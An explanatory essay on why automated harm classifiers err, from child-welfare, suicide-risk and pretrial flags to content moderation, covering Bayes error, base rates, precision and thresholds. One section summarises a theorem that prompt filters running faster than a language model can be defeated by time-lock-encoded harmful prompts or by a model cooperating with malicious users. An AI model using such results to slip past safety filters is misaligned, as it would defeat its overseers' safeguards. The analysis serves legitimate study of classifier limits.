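# Error in automated harm classifiers and how far people should rely on their flags

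## What a harm flag is and how it can be wrong

A harm classifier scores cases, such as messages, accounts, patients, families or defendants, for the presence or future risk of harm. If a score passes a chosen level (the threshold), the system gives a signal (the flag), and in most settings a person then decides what to do. Social networks, AI companies, hospitals, courts and welfare agencies all use such systems. All of them miss some harm and flag some cases in which there is none.

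### From a phone call to a flag

On the Wednesday after Thanksgiving 2016 a preschool teacher phoned the child-abuse hotline in Pittsburgh. A three-year-old had told him about a man bleeding and shaking in her home, and he had seen on the news that her mother's boyfriend had died there of an overdose. The science journalist Dan Hurley (2018), in *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?*, followed the case through the county's files. Timothy Byrne, the screener who took the call, found allegations against the family going back to 2008, all unsubstantiated, and the new report fell short of the legal minimum for opening an investigation. He typed in "Low risk", according to the reprint of Hurley's article in the Irish Examiner, *Can an algorithm tell when kids are in danger?*

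Last, Byrne clicked the icon for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county had introduced that August. The score was 19 out of 20.

According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the first version of the tool took more than 100 facts about each child from county records and weighted them with a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning many facts into one probability. Each child got two scores from 1 to 20. One estimated the risk that a court would place the child in care within two years if the county investigated, and the other the risk that someone would report the family again within two years if it did not. The screener saw the highest score on the referral. If the placement score was above a threshold, the tool labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, supervisors could override the label,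 and often did. While that version was in use, the county investigated 61% of the referrals with that label.

Hurley gives the score but not the label, though the supervisor could have declined to investigate whatever the label was. The supervisor and Byrne sent the case on for investigation. The caseworker who visited found little furniture and no beds, but also food in the refrigerator, working appliances and three children who had no worries about their mother's care. The case looked like a false alarm until two months later, when the caseworker made her seventh call to the mother's drug-treatment centre and learned that the mother had failed her last three drug tests. The county got an emergency order from a judge and removed the children that day.

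The flag was right by the tool's own standard, since the tool predicts placement and placement followed. But a placement of this kind depends on someone investigating the family. If Byrne's own rating had stood, probably nobody from the county would have rung the treatment centre, and the county would have recorded the same family as one in which nothing happened. The county defends using placement as its measure on the grounds that investigators cannot see the score and that a judge decides on placement, with lawyers for all sides. That addresses the worry that a high score sways investigators, but it doesn't show how many families with low scores would have looked just as bad after seven phone calls.

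### Where people use harm flags

Harm flags are also used outside child protection. Social networks score posts for abuse, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). AI companies score users' requests and their models' responses. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes possible consequences ranging from quietly changing the model's instructions to closing the user's account. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) scans its patients' health records every month and flags the 0.1% with the highest predicted suicide risk so that staff can contact them and draw up safety plans, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). Some American judges see a "violence flag" from a points system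 called the Public Safety Assessment when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

The pretrial flag is simple enough to work out by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) assigns two points for a current violent offence, one more if the defendant is 20 or younger, one for a charge already pending, one for any earlier conviction, and one or two for earlier violent convictions. A defendant with at least four of the seven possible points gets the flag. A 19-year-old with no convictions, arrested for a violent offence while another charge is pending, has four points and is flagged, while a 21-year-old in the same position has three and is not. Somebody had to choose the threshold, and it turns a gradual difference in score into a yes or a no, even though nobody thinks that the risk jumps at a birthday.

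### Detecting harm and predicting it

Some classifiers check for existing harm, and others estimate the chance of future harm. Both produce flags, but their errors have different causes.

The simplest case is detecting a known illegal image. Software converts the file into a short numerical signature, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of images that people have already confirmed as illegal. *Separating fact from fiction on the technology used to detect child sexual abuse*, by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline for such material, explains that the system only checks whether a number is in a database. A new image has no entry there, and *Understanding CSAM detection*, by the industry body Tech Coalition, warns that hash matching does not identify new material. Perceptual hashing, a looser form that also matches altered copies, has a "non-negligible" rate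 of both misses and false positives according to Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, and users have to trust that whoever built the database put the right images in it. Still, the flag is either right or wrong when it is raised, and a person who opens the file can usually tell which.

It is usually hard to judge whether a flag is wrong, because many harms depend on a rule or on intent. Meta checks its removals by having people label a sample of them, with a third labeller breaking the tie when two disagree, but Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that labellers make mistakes too. Requests to an AI model can be even harder to judge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A question about those toxins may read the same whether it comes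 from a pharmacologist or a poisoner, because the text does not show the asker's intent.

Some flags predict whether harm will happen, such as whether a defendant will assault someone next year. That outcome is not yet settled and may depend partly on events that no record could contain, so some of the error is irreducible. Because the person who gets the flag cannot check it against the harm, they can only look at more evidence about the risk.

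Prediction also needs a recorded event to stand in for the harm. The pretrial tool predicts arrest, which leaves out offences that the police never hear about and includes arrests of people who did nothing. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* now describes its score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm, while the county's technical answers for the first version describe the likelihood of placement and repeat reports. Harm and these recorded events can each occur without the other.

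The share of flags that are correct can depend heavily on which event counts as the harm. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model*, recomputed the VA's suicide risk scores for five months of 2018 and checked what happened to each patient in the following 30 days. For the same patients and the same flags, about 0.05% of flags were correct when the harm was death by suicide, and 5.2% were correct when it was death or attempted suicide, almost a hundred times as many.

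Finally, a prediction can lead people to prevent what it predicts. A veteran who gets a call from a clinician and does not attempt suicide counts as a false positive, although the flag may have prompted a call that helped. Harris and his co-authors think this effect was small in their data, because an earlier evaluation of the programme had found a 5% drop in recorded attempts and no effect on deaths. It would be a serious problem for measuring error in a more effective programme.

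### The four outcomes

Suppose that a classifier scores 1,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful, and flags 150.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 60 (correct flags) | 90 (false positives) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 (misses) | 810 (correctly left alone) | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a flagged case in which there is no harm. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful case that the classifier did not flag. The usual rates all come from dividing one number in this table by another:

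| Rate | What to divide | Here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | harmful cases by all cases | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Sensitivity (also recall) | flagged harmful cases by all harmful cases | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| False-positive rate | flagged harmless cases by all harmless cases | 90 / 900 = 10% |
| Precision (in medicine, positive predictive value) | flagged harmful cases by all flagged cases | 60 / 150 = 40% |
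| Accuracy | correctly classified cases by all cases | 870 / 1,000 = 87% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that are flagged, and it is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. Here the classifier wrongly flagged 90 of 900 harmless cases, so its false-positive rate is 10%. Those 90 errors were among 150 flags, so 60% of the flags are wrong. Someone reviewing a flag wants to know the chance that it is right, which is called precision.

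Companies can choose between denominators too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives two figures for the same wrongful removals: about one in ten of the items removed, and fewer than one in 1,000 of all the items that people posted. Both are correct. The larger figure is the one that matters to a user whose post has just disappeared. (By the first half of 2026 precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so the one in ten has hardly moved on Facebook.)

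Accuracy is the most familiar of the five rates and often the least informative. A classifier that flagged nothing would find no harm but would still get 900 of the 1,000 cases right. Its accuracy would be 90%, higher than the 87% in the example. This problem gets worse as harm gets rarer. In the VA data, the model flagged 6,276 of about 6.28 million patients a month. On average, 179 patients died by suicide in the next 30 days, of whom 3.4 had been flagged. The model was 99.9% accurate even though it had not flagged 98.1% of the patients who died, and flagging nobody would have been 99.997% accurate.

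"Accuracy" can also mean different things. Hurley reported that the Pittsburgh tool's "accuracy" had risen from around 78% to more than 90%. The county later corrected a technical error and put the first version's figure at 70%. It explained that the figure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later placed in care than to a randomly chosen child who was not. This measures how well the tool ranks children, regardless of the threshold for a flag, so no one can tell from it how many flags are wrong.

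### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold can only add flags. Some of the new ones will fall on harmful cases that the classifier had missed, and some on harmless cases, so misses go down and false positives go up. Raising it does the reverse. Take the same 1,000 cases again, with made-up but plausible numbers:

| | Misses | False positives | Precision | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
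| Lower threshold | 10 | 270 | 25% | 72% |
| Original threshold | 40 | 90 | 40% | 87% |
| Higher threshold | 60 | 10 | 80% | 93% |
| Better classifier | 20 | 20 | 80% | 96% |

The top three rows show the same classifier, with the same ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Its accuracy is highest in the row where it misses the most harmful cases. Only the last row has fewer errors of both kinds than the original, and that improvement requires better information or a better way of using it.

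Choosing a threshold means choosing which errors to accept, and the people who run these systems do so for very different reasons. Allegheny County set its threshold to catch as many children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury as possible. The VA flags a fixed share of its patients, so staff get a list of about the same length every month, whatever the level of risk. Microsoft sells a filter for abusive content and lets customers set the threshold, so two companies using the same classifier can make quite different mistakes.

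Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the trade-off in January 2025, when he announced that the company's filters would require much higher confidence before removing a post. "It means we're going to catch less bad stuff," he said in remarks that Tech Policy Press transcribed, but fewer innocent people would lose posts and accounts. Meta then reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These figures fit the trade-off but are weak evidence for it, because Meta had also switched off some error-prone systems, given others better signals and added layers of human review. It attributed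 the rise in bullying and harassment to a spike in March, and only part of the rise in violent content to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. It expected many false positives but judged that a miss could be catastrophic. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer of these diversions in biology. It is hard to tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive boundary, because Anthropic describes both changes but doesn't report the number of misses before or after. It says the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, and it expects some false positives to remain.

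### What there is to find out

Better classifiers can reduce both false flags and misses, so why do errors remain after the makers of a classifier have done their best? What should a caseworker, judge or moderator do differently, given that a flag may be false and an unflagged case may be a miss? And should designers aim for accuracy, when a system can be 99.9% accurate and still miss nearly every death?

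Answering these questions takes several kinds of evidence. Mathematical results hold for any classifier that meets their assumptions, but they don't give the error rate of a particular one. Error rates can be measured, but the measurements are only as reliable as the labels, and people seldom label the cases that weren't flagged. Laboratory experiments can isolate a flag's effect by showing people the same case with and without it, though the participants have little to lose if they are wrong. Field studies observe people who have more to lose, but often without a randomised comparison. Allegheny County, for example, decided against a trial, mainly for practical reasons, and its evaluators compared referrals from before and after the tool was introduced. Case records can show how a particular warning went wrong, but they reveal very little about how often that happens. Weighing the harm of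 missing a child in danger against the harm of investigating a family needlessly requires ethical argument. Laws and policies set out what people must do with a flag, though people don't always follow them.

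## Theory: why some error always remains

Suppose that a classifier has identical records for 100 cases, 20 of which will end in harm. It has to give all 100 the same score, so any threshold will flag either all of them or none. Flagging all of them produces 80 false positives, while flagging none misses the 20 harmful cases. Flagging a random half would produce, on average, 10 misses and 40 false positives. No rule can do better on average than flagging none and making 20 errors.

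### The minimum error

To put this generally, write x for everything the classifier knows about a case, and η(x), with the Greek letter eta, for the chance of harm among cases with that x. A rule that leaves such cases alone is wrong with probability η(x), and a rule that flags them is wrong with probability 1 − η(x). A rule that flags some of them at random lands somewhere in between. So no yes-or-no rule can have an expected error below

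average over all cases of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)).

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. The argument assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it holds equally for a points system, a neural network and a panel of experts reading the same file. The rule that reaches the minimum flags a case when its chance of harm is above one half. Here is how that works out for 1,000 cases in three groups:

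| Chance of harm in the group | Cases | Harmful cases | Choice with fewest errors | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 700 | 14 | leave alone | 14 misses |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | leave alone | 40 misses |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | flag | 30 false positives |
| All | 1,000 | 124 | | 84 |

This classifier assigns every group its exact risk, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it is still wrong 84 times. The minimum is zero only if every group's chance of harm is either 0 or 1, which means that no harmful case looks exactly like a harmless one.

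The formula counts a miss and a false positive as equally bad, but many people would disagree. Someone who thinks a miss is ten times worse would also flag the 20% group. That cuts misses from 54 to 14 but raises false positives from 30 to 190, so total errors rise from 84 to 204. Changing the threshold can change which errors occur, but no threshold gets the total below 84.

When harm is rare, the minimum error rate is also a poor guide to how much the unavoidable error matters. It can never exceed the base rate, because flagging no one has an error rate equal to it. Even among the veterans whom the VA's model flagged, the share who died by suicide within 30 days was far below one half. If that share is far below one half in every group of veterans, flagging no one produces the fewest errors, even though it misses every death.

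### Why cases that look alike turn out differently

For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a long-running study of thousands of American children born around 2000. In an earlier competition, hundreds of researchers had used 12,942 facts about each child, collected between birth and age nine, to predict outcomes such as school grades at 15. The best model for grades scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Lundberg's team deliberately included many families in which the child had done much better or much worse than that model predicted.

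The team measured squared error, which has two parts. The first, which they call irreducible error, is the spread of outcomes among people with identical records. The second, learning error, is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. For a yes-or-no outcome, the spread is η(1 − η), or 0.16 in the 20% group. Like the minimum above, it is zero only when η is 0 or 1.

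They describe three sources of irreducible error, one of which is events that happen after the records end. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died and she eventually dropped out of school. Charles, who attended an online school, moved from the family dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, below the predicted 3.15, and it recovered once his mother found out.

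Error also comes from facts that somebody could have recorded but didn't. For example, Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents gave her health insurance and an address in a better school district. Her grade point average was 0.71 points higher than predicted.

The last source of error is facts that the survey recorded badly. At nine, Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother, and she chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police on her, but the model received the same answer for her as for every other child who chose that option. The model predicted that her average would be 2.71, and it was 1.25.

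Harm classifiers have the same gaps as models that predict grades. A pretrial score can't include what happens to a defendant after the hearing. The text of a question about snake venom doesn't include the asker's intent. And the pretrial violence flag uses age only coarsely, distinguishing defendants who are 20 or younger from those who are older.

The interviews are better evidence that these sources exist than of how much each one matters. In hindsight, people can find a story to explain almost any outcome, and Lundberg and colleagues say only that the events "may have caused" the surprises. As a precaution, the person leading each interview did not know the child's grades. Most discouragingly, the researchers found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. For example, the information missing in Lola's case was of no use for Charles.

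### What "irreducible" depends on

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to some set of information. They distinguish epistemic error, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatoric error, which comes from randomness in the world. Epistemic error includes using the wrong kind of model, measuring the outcome badly, and missing or mismeasuring facts about the person. By this distinction, much of what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible is epistemic. Somebody could have asked about Lola's neighbour, and a better question could have distinguished Hennessey's home from one that was merely distant.

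Yan and Rahal also argue that nobody can know how much of today's error is truly random, because finding out would require eliminating every other kind first. They worry that talk of unpredictability will discourage work that might prevent bad outcomes. They point to newer studies that use administrative records and children's essays.

The group of 100 cases with 20 harmful ones illustrates their point. If a new fact splits it into 25 cases with 15 harmful and 75 cases with 5 harmful, the best rule flags the smaller group. It then wrongly flags 10 harmless cases and misses 5 harmful ones, for 15 errors, down from 20. If the new fact instead splits the group into two halves, with 15 harmful cases in one and 5 in the other, the estimates of risk improve, but the minimum stays at 20 because most cases in each half are still harmless. A new fact may therefore leave the minimum unchanged, though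 it can never raise it.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error as fixed by the task and say it changes if the task changes. Yan and Rahal don't dispute that a given set of information has a minimum error. Their objection shows that the best model's score of 0.19 doesn't establish that nobody could ever do much better, because the unexplained part mixes irreducible error with learning error, and the interviews can't separate them.

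For somebody acting on a flag, the weaker claim is usually enough. Timothy Byrne, the screener in Pittsburgh, had the county's records and one phone call, and the possibility of a better dataset in ten years did not make his score more certain that day. Some facts also emerge too late to be in any dataset. Yan and Rahal note that it is easier to predict someone's vote at the next election than three elections ahead. They also accept that collecting more detail raises privacy questions, so there may be information that would lower the minimum error but that an agency still shouldn't have.

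### When people disagree about what harm is

The argument so far assumes that each case is either harmful or harmless, even if the classifier's inputs don't settle which. But people who read the same post, with the same information, can disagree about whether it is abusive. Suppose that 70% of competent reviewers would say yes. Flagging the post contradicts 30% of them, and leaving it alone contradicts 70%. The formula for the minimum error still applies, with η as the share of reviewers who would call the case harmful. More information about the post may not help, because the reviewers have already read all of it.

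Organisations often settle such cases by a vote, as Meta does when it brings in a third labeller, but the resulting label depends on which reviewers vote. If 60% of reviewers would call a case harmful, a panel of three picked at random will call it harmful about 65% of the time and harmless about 35% of the time. A classifier that is correct according to one panel will therefore be wrong according to many others.

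Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, measured disagreement of this kind in medicine. They gave AI systems 300 patient cases step by step, so each system had to choose tests and treatments using only the evidence available at that point. Another AI model, acting as judge, rated the potential harm of each decision from 0 to 3, where 2 or more counted as potentially unsafe. Three people with clinical backgrounds also rated a sample of 1,372 decisions, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements to produce the reference standard. The method extends earlier work on AI judges by Diekmann and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite for the finding that such judges struggle with subjective questions like the extent of harm.

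The team reported agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the AI judge and the reference standard was 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, but only 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe. The judge flagged 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while 23.5% were unsafe according to the reference standard. At those rates, the two would agree on half of all decisions by chance, so a kappa of 0.21 means they agreed on about 60%. If the reference standard is treated as the truth, only about a third of the judge's flags were right.

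A better judge might close part of that gap. This one was a fairly small model that erred mostly in one direction, which a higher threshold could partly correct. Disagreement among the clinicians is harder to fix. In a separate pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions, and they agreed on whether the potential harm was moderate or severe with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of only 0.16. That figure may be unusually low because all 50 decisions were suspected errors, which left few obviously safe cases to agree on. But Chen and colleagues also found that clinicians weigh omissions differently and draw the line between moderate and severe harm in different places, so they conclude that a safety rate holds only relative to a stated standard.

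A clear written rule can reduce this sort of disagreement, and an organisation can declare one panel's verdict final. A classifier could then in principle match the official labels exactly, but people who reject the rule would still regard some of the classifier's flags as mistakes.

### Too little data, old data and people who adapt

The minimum error is the error of a classifier that knows each group's risk exactly. Real classifiers have to estimate that risk from past cases. If the true chance of harm in a group is 45%, the best choice is not to flag it. But if the classifier has seen only 20 past cases from the group, there is about a one in four chance that more than half of them were harmful. A classifier that goes by that count will then flag the group and be wrong 55% of the time.

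When a dataset has thousands of facts about each person, most people match nobody else on all of them. Lundberg and colleagues had 2,121 children to learn from and 12,942 facts about each. They point out that even if every fact were a yes or no, there would be more possible combinations than atoms in the universe. An expert could simplify the problem by choosing 1,000 facts and allowing only pairs of them to interact, but that would still leave 500,500 quantities to estimate.

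The effect of more data therefore depends on what is added. Adding cases reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Recording more facts about each case reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error because it divides the same people into smaller groups. This problem is worse for rare harms such as suicide, because there are few harmful cases to learn from.

Even a well-trained classifier learns from past data, so it can make more errors if conditions change after training, which is called drift. Suppose the chance of harm in a group rises from 20% to 60%. A classifier that keeps not flagging anyone in the group now makes 60 errors in every 100 cases, while flagging everyone would make 40. Yan and Rahal's formula assumes no drift, and they acknowledge that this may not hold in the real world. Drift can also occur when people's behavior stays the same. If police begin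 arresting more people for the same conduct, a tool that predicts arrest will underestimate the chance of arrest.

Retraining can correct for drift, but only once enough new outcomes have come in. The Pittsburgh tool predicted placement within two years, so its developers had to wait two years to see a full set of outcomes for any new group of children.

People who change their behaviour to avoid a flag can raise the minimum possible error, whereas ordinary drift makes a classifier perform worse than it could. For example, suppose a classifier sensibly leaves alone a group of 1,000 similar-looking cases, 10 of them harmful. If 40 people whom it used to flag correctly make themselves look like members of this group, the group grows to 1,040 cases, 50 of them harmful. Leaving the group alone now means 50 misses, and flagging it means 990 false positives. Retraining won't restore the old performance,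 because the information that used to separate these people from the rest is gone.

How much this matters depends on who controls the information. A defendant can't change his age before a hearing, and a parent can't edit the county's records, but someone who writes a post or a prompt controls nearly everything the classifier sees. Adapting may also defeat the writer's purpose, since an insult too veiled for any classifier to detect may go unnoticed by its target.

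### A limit on computing time

In all these cases the classifier lacks some knowledge. A classifier can also err when it has all the information it needs but too little time to work out what follows from it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about this for filters that screen prompts before they reach a language model.

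One theorem concerns an untrusted language model and a filter that runs faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's internal workings when in use. The filter must let innocent prompts through with high probability, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. A filter that lets the innocent prompts through therefore lets the harmful ones through almost as often.

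The theorem depends on the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a fixed, large amount of computing to solve. Using many computers at once doesn't make solving them faster. The standard example, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, involves repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can use a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

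The prompt and the model together determine whether the response will be harmful, so Bayes error plays no part here, and a filter with unlimited time could get every case right. The error comes entirely from the filter being faster than the model.

Ball and colleagues also show that if the model cooperates with malicious users, the result holds under weaker and more standard cryptographic assumptions than time-lock puzzles. It then covers every filter that runs in polynomial time, which is the usual theoretical meaning of "efficient". Again assuming time-lock puzzles, they prove that for some models and some definitions of harm, every efficient filter that checks the model's responses fails, even one that has more computing time than the model.

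In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in a blog post, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that the new algorithm covers 3-SAT and closely related problems. It does not improve on existing algorithms for many other hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT makes them much larger. Time-lock puzzles do not rest on the hypothesis, so its refutation does not by itself undermine them.

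A proof that P = NP would rule out both time-lock puzzles and the weaker assumptions, because every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve. The question was still open in December, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Such forecasts have a poor record, however. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to foresee AI models finding proofs within five years, and says he has given up predicting what they will prove next.

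The most direct threat came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems. If the weaknesses make it easier to find the two primes behind a large product, the 1996 puzzle no longer works, because a filter could use the shortcut too. The companies said that the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers are unaffected.

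The theorem would still hold, because it needs only some time-lock puzzle to exist. Ball and colleagues cite more recent puzzles built on a version of "learning with errors", a problem from the mathematics of lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Anthropic also published new findings about lattices on 30 November. Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that they include a quantum attack on certain structured lattices that would take astronomical resources, but that they do not improve known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice cryptography or weaken systems built on unstructured lattices. Shafi Goldwasser is a leading authority on the subject, but she also co-authored the theorem and co-founded an encryption company. On the public evidence, the assumption that time-lock puzzles exist still looks sound,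 though there is some doubt about its best-known version.

Even if its assumption holds, the theorem proves only that some models defeat fast filters, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in the proof are contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. In their example, thieves in 2016 used a flaw once regarded as a theoretical curiosity to steal more than $60 million from a system built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary filter on an ordinary model will fail.

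The main theorem also does not cover a filter that is as powerful as the model or one that can read the model's internals. Ball and colleagues argue that anyone who trusted an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model. This argument works well for an outside auditor, who has to take a company's model as it is, but less well for the company, which can inspect the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot achieve safety. The theorem supports this conclusion if "safety" means a guarantee for every possible model, but it does not show that such filters are useless. A filter that fails against one carefully built source of prompts may still stop most of the harmful requests that people actually send.

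### How strong the claim is for different tasks

The claim that no classifier can be perfect is weakest for near-exact matching of known files. Whether a file is on the list can be determined from the file itself, so η is almost always 0 or 1 and the minimum error is close to zero. The remaining errors come from wrong entries on the list or loose matching, and better engineering can reduce both. The minimum error is this low only for deciding whether a file is on the list.

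The claim that some error always remains is stronger for judgement of new content. Reviewers disagree about what is harmful, the text often leaves out the writer's intent, and people who want to avoid a flag can change what they write. A clearer rule or more context would lower the error, sometimes by a lot, and nearly everybody agrees on many cases. No theorem sets a minimum error rate for this kind of judgement as a whole. The case for lasting error rests on evidence like the clinicians' ratings, and such evidence could be quite different for spam, for example.

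The claim that some error always remains is strongest for predictions of what people will do. These can have all the problems of classifying content, since someone must still decide what counts as harm and record it properly, and they also depend on events that have not happened yet. Yan and Rahal are right that nobody knows how far better information could reduce the error. But to eliminate it, someone would have to be able to predict, from the record on the day of the decision, every later event that affects the outcome, including whether a boy will do his schoolwork in the dining room or the basement.

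## Theory: what a flag is worth and when to act on it

A hypothetical classifier screens 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%, so it flags 900 of the harmful cases and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are right, so the probability that a flag is right (the precision) is about 15%, not 90%. Among the 94,150 cases without a flag, 100 are harmful, or about 0.1%.

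### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answer, and it is easiest to use with odds. Before anyone sees a flag, there is one harmful case for every 99 harmless ones, so the odds of harm are 1:99. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 90% / 5% = 18, because flags are 18 times as common among harmful cases as among harmless ones. The rule is

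odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

Multiplying the prior odds of 1:99 by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives 18:99, or 2:11. Two flagged cases are harmful for every 11 that are harmless, so the probability that a flagged case is harmful is 2/13, or about 15%. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10% / 95%, which cuts the odds of harm from 1:99 to about 1:940.

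So a flag can be strong evidence and still usually be wrong. The classifier flags less than 6% of the cases, and those cases contain 90% of the harm. Someone who ignored the flags because 85% of them are false would be ignoring that harm too.

The odds form also keeps the classifier separate from the population. If the same classifier screened a population with a base rate of 10%, 67% of its flags would be right, and at a base rate of 0.1% fewer than 2% would be. (This assumes that the sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same in the new population, which they may not.)

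Tests often use a far higher share of harmful cases than a real service would see, which can make their precision very misleading. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, score emails for signs of phishing. About half of their test emails were phishing or spam. The model caught 93.8% of these and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the legitimate emails, so 96% of its flags were right. In an inbox where 1% of emails are harmful, the same rates would mean that only 19% of its flags were right.

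Multiplying the odds by 18 is valid only if the flag adds something to what the person already knows. Timothy Byrne, the screener in Pittsburgh, had read the earlier allegations against the family before he saw the score, and the tool drew on the same county's records. If he had formed an estimate from those allegations and then multiplied the odds by the tool's likelihood ratio, he would probably have counted some facts twice. The same problem arises when a second reviewer reads the same file.

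### Getting to 50%

For half the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, false flags would have to fall from 4,950 to 900. That requires a false-positive rate of about 0.9% and a likelihood ratio of 99. Better sensitivity would hardly help. A classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful cases but still flagged 5% of the harmless ones would have a precision of only 17%. When harm is rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate, because there are so many harmless cases.

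A false-positive rate near 1% is achievable for some tasks but hard to guarantee in advance. In the phishing test, Bista's team chose the threshold on a separate set of emails to keep the rate at or below 1%, but it came out at 4%. The model gave only 11 different scores, so there were few thresholds to choose from. The team then tried a method that flags an email only if very few of 2,000 known legitimate emails scored at least as high. This cut the rate to 0.8%, which would mean a precision of about 52% at a base rate of 1%. But sensitivity fell to 87.5%, so twice as many harmful emails got through. The method also guarantees the false-positive rate only while new legitimate emails resemble those 2,000.

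Further evidence can raise the odds that a flagged case is harmful, just as a better classifier would. After a flag those odds are 2:11, so any independent finding 5.5 times as common in harmful cases as in harmless ones makes them even. A failed drug test or a worrying home visit might be enough.

### When a probability is high enough to act

Whether 15% is high enough depends on what somebody proposes to do about it. Let p be the probability of harm, C_FP the cost of acting on a harmless case and C_FN the cost of leaving a harmful case alone. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

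p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for action is 1/21, or about 5%. A flagged case, at 15%, is well above it. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the flag alone does not justify acting.

The harm done by acting on a false flag depends on the step taken, so the same flag can justify some steps and not others. Leaving a child in danger is equally bad whichever step the agency was considering, but a needless phone call does a family far less harm than a needless removal. The flag in the example may well justify the call, but removal would need much more evidence. Russell (2020) similarly argues in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* that offering mentoring to a young offender who didn't need it is likely to do less harm than detaining them.

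The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from someone's threshold how bad they consider a miss compared with a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, acting on every flag in the running example makes sense only for someone who thinks a miss is at least 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

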